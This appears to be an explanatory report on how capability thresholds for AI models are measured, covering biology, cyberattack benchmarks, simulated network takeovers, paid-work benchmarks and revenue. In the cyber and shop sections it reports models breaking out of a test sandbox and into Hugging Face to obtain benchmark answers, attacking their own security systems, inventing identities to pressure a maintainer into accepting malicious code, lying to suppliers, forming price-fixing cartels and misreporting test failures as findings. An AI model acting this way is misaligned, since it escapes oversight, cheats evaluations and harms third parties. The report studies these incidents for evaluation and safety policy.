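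Opus 5's evaluation shows why Anthropic doesn't rely on short automated tests to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several of these tests. Anthropic also gave both models 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan a harmless protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second. It spent much of its time checking its own work. There were only three runs, but the short tests had not revealed this weakness. Anthropic decided, without running any trials with human participants, that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in this area and had not reached the threshold.

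For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic also asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. None of them gave it a 4, and the biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0.

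Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold, citing the model's lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company kept the stronger biology safeguards anyway. It also plans to drop an automated DNA-design test because the scores may not show whether a design would work in a living system. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. This is hard to avoid when the threshold is about replacing experts, but it means the decision depends on a few small groups of people, whose ratings of the same model can range from useless to specialist level.

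## Cyberattacks: hacking puzzles, full attacks and stolen money

Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological weapons because a model can carry out the attack itself, on a copy of a company's network built by an evaluator. All four kinds of evidence exist: hacking puzzles, whole attacks on simulated networks, studies of people working with a model (uplift studies), and real intrusions. Uplift studies have mattered least. When OpenAI explained why it rated Astra as Critical, it cited benchmarks and expert assessments but no uplift study, which fits a threshold about what a model can do without human help.

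### Hacking puzzles

The standard test of component skills is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which comes from competitions for human hackers. An evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or computer, and the model passes if it finds it. Each puzzle needs only a few skills, such as breaking weak encryption, and a computer can check the answer.

Scores on hacking puzzles rose quickly. On OpenAI's puzzles, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public set, and the model succeeded every time. Anthropic no longer considers the set informative about the best models.

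Models are also getting better at the harder puzzles set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives a slightly lower figure for Mythos Preview, 68.6%, and puts GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. Whichever figure is used for Mythos Preview, the test barely separates the two models.

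AISI also converts its puzzle results into time horizons, using an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends, but AISI can't say how far because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

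It did so within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which AISI sets so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Attackers have no such limit, so the time horizon measured under it understates what they could do.

Developers have responded by testing models on real software. CyberGym measures how many of 1,507 known flaws in open-source projects a model can reproduce from a short description of each. Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 67%. Anthropic also gave its models 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked them to turn a crash into a working attack. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models, but its score depended largely on two flaws, which nearly all its successful attacks used whichever crash it started from.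 When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still led, and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than it had with them present, apparently because it stopped spending time on flaws it could recognise but not exploit.

Tests of this kind also saturate at different times. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym. A policy that named ExploitBench would have given a very different picture of the model from one that named ExploitGym.

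### Which stage of an attack costs the most

A model's score on hacking puzzles does not show whether attackers lack the skill being tested. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) divide an attack into seven stages and choose tests for the stages that use the most resources. In their view, a model matters mainly if it greatly reduces the resources needed for one of those stages.

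To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, including NotPetya and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security specialist would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

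| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools for the attack | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Researching the target | 19% | 7 |
| Acting on the final goal, such as stealing data | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the attack | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling the machines remotely | 6% | 3 |
| Installing lasting access | 3% | 2 |

The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished puzzles that covered these bottlenecks. It solved 11 (22%), including only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about avoiding detection but about 6% of those about exploiting flaws. Avoiding detection matters mainly in the later stages, which include the two cheapest. Using the averages in the table, a model that made those two stages free would cut an attacker's costs by about 10%, while one that only halved the cost of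 preparing tools would cut them by 18%. The pattern of successes is therefore a better indicator of danger than the overall score.

This approach links puzzles to harm better, but the link depends on the experts' guesses. Only seven of the 13 attacks had two experts making full estimates. SolarWinds largely determined the average cost of the final stage, which was $525,000 with it and $16,500 without it. The experts estimated the cost of one attack by one skilled person, so a criminal who repeats a cheap stage against thousands of victims might gain more from automating it than the table implies. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI was mostly adding speed and scale, not giving attackers new abilities.

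### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI built its simulated networks, which it calls ranges, because even expert puzzles test skills separately. In the best-known range, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a small corporate network of about 20 machines and has to take it over completely. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. The average of 22 is misleading because the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. A 30% chance of a complete takeover matters more to a network's owner than the average number of steps.

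GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the 95% confidence intervals for three successes (7% to 65%) and six successes (26% to 88%) overlap considerably. But the first success on Cooling Tower suggests real improvement, even though the newer version had the same model name. A developer that tests only at each launch could miss such an improvement.

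These results also depend on how much computing an attacker will pay for. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could afford many failures.

The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because they have no active defenders, the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences, partly because undefended networks will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

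Estimates of how much time defenders have can also differ depending on whether models are tested on puzzles or whole attacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on puzzles, but got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older, on The Last Ones. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. Still, a government that relied on puzzles alone might expect freely available models to catch up sooner than they do on complete attacks. Those extra months matter because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

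### Scores in dollars

Some tests measure success in money. In some of these, researchers copy blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and let an agent try to steal from the copies. The score is the amount the agent would have stolen. Bug-bounty benchmarks use real flaws for which a company has paid a reward, and credit the agent with that reward if it finds, exploits or repairs the flaw.

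Scores measured in simulated stolen money have no fixed maximum, and evaluators can compare them with the cost of running the model. If an agent steals $500 of simulated money for every $100 of computing, that suggests criminals could have a financial incentive to use it, which evaluators can't learn from a puzzle score.

The total dollars an agent steals depends on how rich the targets were as well as on the agent's skill. Suppose a benchmark contains nine contracts holding $10,000 each and one holding $5 million. An agent that robs only the tenth contract scores more than 55 times as much as one that robs the other nine, even if the tenth was the easiest to rob. If the cryptocurrency in the contracts doubles in price, every score doubles too, though no model has improved. Reporting the share of contracts robbed next to the total would show whether an agent had become more able or had only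 found one rich target.

Rewards for reporting bugs reflect what a company is willing to pay, which may be far less than the damage an attacker could do with the same flaw. Neither kind of score covers harm that brings the attacker no money. The attacks in the Google DeepMind survey include one on Ukraine's power grid and the ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, and the amount of money the attackers took would be a poor measure of the harm in either case.

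Dollar scores are therefore most useful for judging theft by criminals who want a profit. They are less useful for the catastrophes that most capability thresholds describe. (Tests of whether a model can earn money legally have some of the same strengths and weaknesses.)

### From a score to expected damage

To measure danger in dollars, someone has to estimate what attackers would do with the model and what it would cost the victims. Risk models, including those of the non-profit SaferAI, attempt this by linking benchmark scores to expected damage. In its simplest form, the calculation is

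expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 criminals each try ten attacks a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Then a new model raises the best score on a puzzle benchmark from 50% to 75%. One expert thinks the chance of a successful attack will rise to 1.5%, which would bring the expected damage to $30 million a year. Another thinks it will rise to 5% and that the model will also attract 2,000 new criminals, which would bring it to $300 million. Both experts are relying on the same benchmark score, without data on what criminals can do with the model.

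The benchmark score is only one input, and someone has to guess how it affects the others. More detailed models split the chance of success into stages, which makes each guess easier to examine but requires more guesses. Google DeepMind's survey shows how unreliable such estimates can be even for past attacks without AI, where the experts had detailed accounts of what the attackers did.

These models still show which assumptions matter. If the result hardly changes when the puzzle score rises but changes tenfold with the number of attackers, a developer should worry more about who has access than about the next benchmark. Using the final figure as a threshold would raise the problem that Koessler and her co-authors identified, because a developer could choose the more optimistic expert.

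### How OpenAI and Anthropic decided

OpenAI did not treat puzzle scores as decisive. It judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model that scored 76%, was very capable in cybersecurity but not High. The following February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). But in the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and was acting because it could not rule this out.

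The decision on Astra was based on more direct evidence. OpenAI suspected that the perfect score on ExploitBench partly reflected answers in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks.

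The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while OpenAI's published examples cover one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that the ability would extend to others. That seems reasonable, since proving it on many systems would mean building a collection of dangerous attacks in order to classify the model. Two days after announcing the decision, OpenAI released Astra with restrictions on advanced hacking work, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Reaching Critical had delayed the release by weeks.

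Anthropic had taken a similar step in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. According to the system card, this restriction did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. In June, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks" and that its safeguards were now strong enough for a general release. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. It gave Mythos 5, the same model without those cyber safeguards, to selected defenders.

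Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of abilities much like those that led OpenAI to declare Astra Critical in September. As with biology, Anthropic could act without deciding whether its model met a definition. But outsiders had no published wording they could use to check that decision or the later one to widen access.

### Intrusions into real systems

Evidence of real-world misuse predates all of these decisions. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, mostly for help with particular tasks such as researching a target or writing scripts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a much more ambitious operation, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, in which a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using AI for espionage. Smith (2025) reported that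 November that Anthropic had called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further cyber and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such reports are the most direct evidence of misuse, but they include only attacks that a developer notices on its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no record with the developer, so a fall in reported cases could mean that attackers had switched to such models.

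In the summer of 2026, models also entered real systems without an attacker directing them. According to Fortune (2026), the most serious case began in early July, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and had cut the test environment off from the internet, except for a tool that installed software. The models found an unknown flaw in that tool and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke into its systems to get them, as OpenAI (2026) later disclosed.

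They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

The ExploitGym score would not have revealed this. Even Astra later solved fewer than half of the tasks, yet a group of models that included the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had already broken into a real company. OpenAI concluded that the abilities AISI had measured on simulated networks do apply in the real world. One incident can't show how often they do, but it partly answers the objection that those networks are too artificial.

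OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The number of incidents a company finds depends partly on how thoroughly it searches. A search of 141,000 test transcripts missed a fourth case. After disclosing that case in September, Anthropic said it had widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

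AISI had deliberately given its models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations between July 25 and 28. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs, and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

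These incidents reflect what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI later built a test in which models facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. A model can therefore become more dangerous in the hands of an attacker while becoming less likely to cause an accident. A threshold based only on incidents could miss the added danger from attackers, and the drop in accident risk could go undetected if the threshold measured only skill.

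### Which evidence came first

| Date | Evidence or decision |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on OpenAI's puzzles |
| September 2025 | Anthropic detects the Chinese espionage campaign |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76%; OpenAI judges it below High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview is the first model to finish The Last Ones; Anthropic restricts access to it |
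| July 2026 | Models enter real systems during tests |
| September 2026 | OpenAI declares Astra Critical |

The July intrusions followed the order one would expect from leading and lagging indicators. Puzzle scores jumped about eight months before the intrusions, and a model completed a whole simulated attack about three months before them. OpenAI had already classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but the tests themselves were not treated as a danger. AISI admits it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

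The espionage campaign broke this order, since Anthropic detected it seven months before any model had finished The Last Ones and five months before OpenAI treated any model as High in cybersecurity. Tests on simulated networks measure what a model can do alone, whereas a state's hackers can choose the targets and take over when the model gets stuck. An evaluator who waited for a model to complete a whole attack unaided would have missed the danger. An uplift study with skilled hackers would have more closely matched what happened.

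Scores on hacking puzzles did not give a usable warning of the campaign either. The score of OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 76% in three months, so an alert set at 50% would have gone off only in November, after the campaign had begun.

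## Paid work and revenue as triggers

None of the capability thresholds in the current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI depends on revenue or on money that a model has earned. California's SB 53 uses revenue only to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. Google DeepMind's old autonomy level came closest to an earnings trigger, since a model reached it partly by acquiring resources on its own.

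Money still has some appeal as a danger signal because a customer who pays has accepted a whole piece of work, and because earnings, like the amounts stolen in some simulated hacking tests, have no maximum. But the money could be of two kinds. A model's own earnings, from running a business or doing freelance jobs, are evidence of what it can do alone. The revenue its developer gets by selling access to it reflects how much customers will pay to use it.

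### Two proposals for a test in dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed the best-known earnings test in 2023. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because he believed it did not show what a system can do or understand (Fortune, 2023). In his "modern Turing test", an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. In the wording quoted by Analytics India Magazine, it must do so "on a retail web platform in a few months". Suleyman wanted to learn whether a machine is "capable of making a meaningful impact in the world", as quoted by ACS, Australia's professional body for computing.

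He offered this as a milestone. No safeguard follows if a model passes, and Microsoft's own framework does not use the test.

The test would also need changes before a safety policy could use it. One success might be luck. An agent that stakes its $100,000 on a fair bet paying ten times the stake will pass 10% of the time without any business skill, and if a developer runs ten such agents, the chance that at least one passes is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). The developer would have to fund many attempts to tell skill from luck. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that when Suleyman restated the test in January 2026, he specified that the AI must make the money legally. This requirement is sensible for a milestone, but a model that could raise $1 million only by extortion would fail the test, even though it would meet the income part of ARC Evals' definition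 of replication.

OpenAI and Microsoft put a much larger sum in a contract. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces their agreement that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had set a more precise test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

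The $100 billion profit figure was based on what OpenAI owed its investors, not on what an AI system could do. Profit also depends on spending. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a very capable system could have existed for years before the company made $100 billion. The reported wording required only the ability to generate the profits, which someone would have had to forecast. OpenAI would have gained if the threshold was declared met early, and Microsoft if it was declared met late, regardless of how dangerous the system was.

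In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had named no panel members and published no criteria. In April 2026, a new agreement made OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concludes that this ended the AGI clause. The companies had replaced a number with expert judgement and then abandoned the trigger. Some safety policies have also replaced numbers with judgement, but a safety policy that dropped its trigger would lose its purpose.

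### Benchmarks made from paid jobs

Without opening a business, researchers can test many of the skills that earning money requires. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, with payouts totalling $1 million. In some, the model writes code, and automated tests check whether it works. In others, it acts as a manager and must choose the same freelancer's proposal that the real manager chose. Its score is the total fees for the jobs it gets right. The best model in OpenAI's first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about $400,000, but that result is now far out of date.

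Counting fees gives more weight to work that clients value, but a few large payouts can dominate the total, as they can in simulated thefts. The measure also requires actual prices, not estimates. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes a similar benchmark of more than 1,100 tasks with estimated prices. It reports an average price of around $306 and a total of roughly $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at that average would total only about $340,000.

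*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts compare the model's product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with a professional's. In 2025 the best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality, and scores were rising roughly linearly.

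OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and an automated grader. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, has since extended the benchmark with tasks that it keeps private. Mercor reports these scores:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
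| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The private tasks may simply be harder, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that developers need new ones. But greater difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 moves from last place among these five models on the public tasks to first on the private ones. Some developers may have trained on work that closely resembles the public tasks. A threshold of 80% on the public tasks would have caught every model in the table except Fable 5.

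*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete freelance projects. The Decoder reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000, collected from 358 freelancers. They include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. In one, the AI has to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone and deliver both a 3D model and realistic pictures. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

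In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, that model reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

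Better elicitation accounts for some of the early rise. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each model a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It had also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The center found that this second agent improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

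Human grading is slow, so the center also built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge ranked models well, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% when human graders had given it 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% when they had given it 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge had to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are still poor at operating such software. If a developer had set an alert at 15% and relied on the AI judge, both models would have triggered it too early.

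A model's success rate on the index's projects does not fall as the time a professional needed rises, and it may rise slightly. Time horizons rely on success rates falling as tasks get longer. Models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. The type of work seems to matter more than its length, so a time horizon measured on software tasks may be a poor guide to other paid work.

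### Running a shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a model can run a simulated vending machine business, where mistakes can keep costing money for months, unlike in a freelance project that ends on delivery. The paper chose this task partly because a model would need to acquire money in many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects cash, while another model writes the suppliers' replies and a formula determines how many customers buy. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Each model attempted the task five times, and one person did it once, for five hours.

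| Who ran the machine | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Every model had runs that went badly wrong, which a test of the separate steps would have missed because each step was easy for these models. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, could not stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Running out of memory did not seem to cause these failures, since they had no clear connection with when a model's memory filled up.

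The final sum can still be misleading, as when Gemini 1.5 Flash sold about a third as many items as GPT-4o but finished with more money. An agent that does almost nothing for a few weeks keeps most of its $500, while one that trades badly for months can lose it. *AutoVend* (2026) says that final results generally reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, and that newer business benchmarks therefore also track progress or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

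Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and, according to the research group Epoch AI, adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. A slide published by AI Engineer (2026) lists it at 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown. In a competitive version, several models run rival vending machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and then sold below it.

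Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model lying to a supplier about a cheaper quote from a rival. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs, which makes the benchmark, tells models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, so the instructions partly explain this behaviour. But a model can raise its balance through better management or more deception, which are different problems for a safety policy, and the balance alone doesn't show which it used.

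Anthropic and Andon Labs also tested a real shop, Project Vend, in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. A version of Claude called Claudius dealt with the customers, some of whom were trying to trick it. Anthropic reported that Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For a second phase, the two companies gave it a newer model and made other changes to the set-up. Any difference in profit between the phases could therefore come from the model, the set-up or the customers. Anthropic can't isolate the model's effect by rerunning the same months with the old model, as it could in a simulation.

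### What a model's earnings measure

Earnings measure one danger fairly directly, that of a model replicating on its own. Such a model has to earn at least as much as it spends on computing, so the relevant figure is its income minus its computing costs. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate. The average project is worth $600, and the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If the model was equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects, its 15.8% success rate would have brought in about $95 per attempt, less than the $150 limit. A 41.3% success rate would bring in about $248. An agent that always spent $150 would break even at a success rate of 25%. The leading model passed that rate some time between the two results.

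This does not mean that Fable 5.2 could support itself. Its costs may differ from Fable 5's, and an agent working on its own would have to find clients, persuade them to pay, and keep a good reputation while failing more than half of its projects. It would also need the applications and hardware that the center supplied. Still, a threshold based on net income would address the concern about replication better than one based on gross earnings or a general benchmark score.

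For most other dangers, earnings are a poor measure because they depend on how scarce a skill is. Suppose clients will pay $600 for a project while only one company's agent can do it. If ten companies then offer equally good agents, competition might push the price down to $20, even though the agents are as capable as before. An earnings threshold would therefore become harder to reach as a capability spreads, which is when a dangerous capability would be hardest to contain.

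A model can also be dangerous without earning anything. There is no legal market for guiding someone through making a pathogen, and a developer may give away an open-weight model that is good at hacking. Conversely, a harmless translation program with ten million subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in $2.4 billion a year.

Skill tests have the opposite weakness, since they can miss what makes paid work hard. Epoch AI has studied this by giving models its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the October 2026 round. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task.

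At that point, the two models were close both on real work and on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 37 benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were again roughly level on the index, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a 17-point gap that the index would not have predicted.

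Many of the models' mistakes involved judgement. In a pilot experiment in the October round, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of their runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, models relied too heavily on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. Models can rarely make such mistakes on benchmark questions with fixed answers.

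None of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The 17-point gap was visible because the graders gave credit for separate parts of each task. If Epoch had recorded only whether employees would accept each piece of work, all six models would have scored zero.

How models rank also depends on the kind of work tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance, biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite poor results in software engineering. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, since AI will affect some fields far more than others. Their own choice of fields is also more useful for judging danger, because a field's contribution to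 GDP has little to do with how much harm someone could do with expertise in it.

Epoch's average is also a limited measure of change over time. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the set after Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing solved tasks, the average could stay at 65% while models take over more of its employees' work.

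### Revenue from selling models

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. If companies pay more for AI, they are probably getting more use from it. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. He later put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected $90 billion by the end of that year.

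Faster growth in the total does not necessarily mean that AI is improving faster. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it increased. Suppose one company starts with $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $100 million and grows tenfold:

| Year | Larger company at the start | Smaller company at the start | Total | Growth in total |
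|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.1 billion | |
| 1 | $3.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $4.5 billion | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | $12.3 billion | $10.0 billion | $22.3 billion | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | $42.9 billion | $100.0 billion | $142.9 billion | 6.4-fold |

The total's growth rate rises every year, even though neither company's growth rate does. A trigger set at sixfold growth would therefore go off in the third year without any change in how fast either company was improving its models or winning customers.

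Revenue growth can also slow while models keep improving. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd thought this growth was unlikely to last, because there was too little computing power to serve so many customers and Anthropic could raise prices only so far. Prices also don't closely track usefulness. He estimated that Claude could complete a coding task for about $0.30 that would take a person an hour and cost $30. If customers paid the lower price, the revenue would be only 1% of what they would otherwise have spent on the work.

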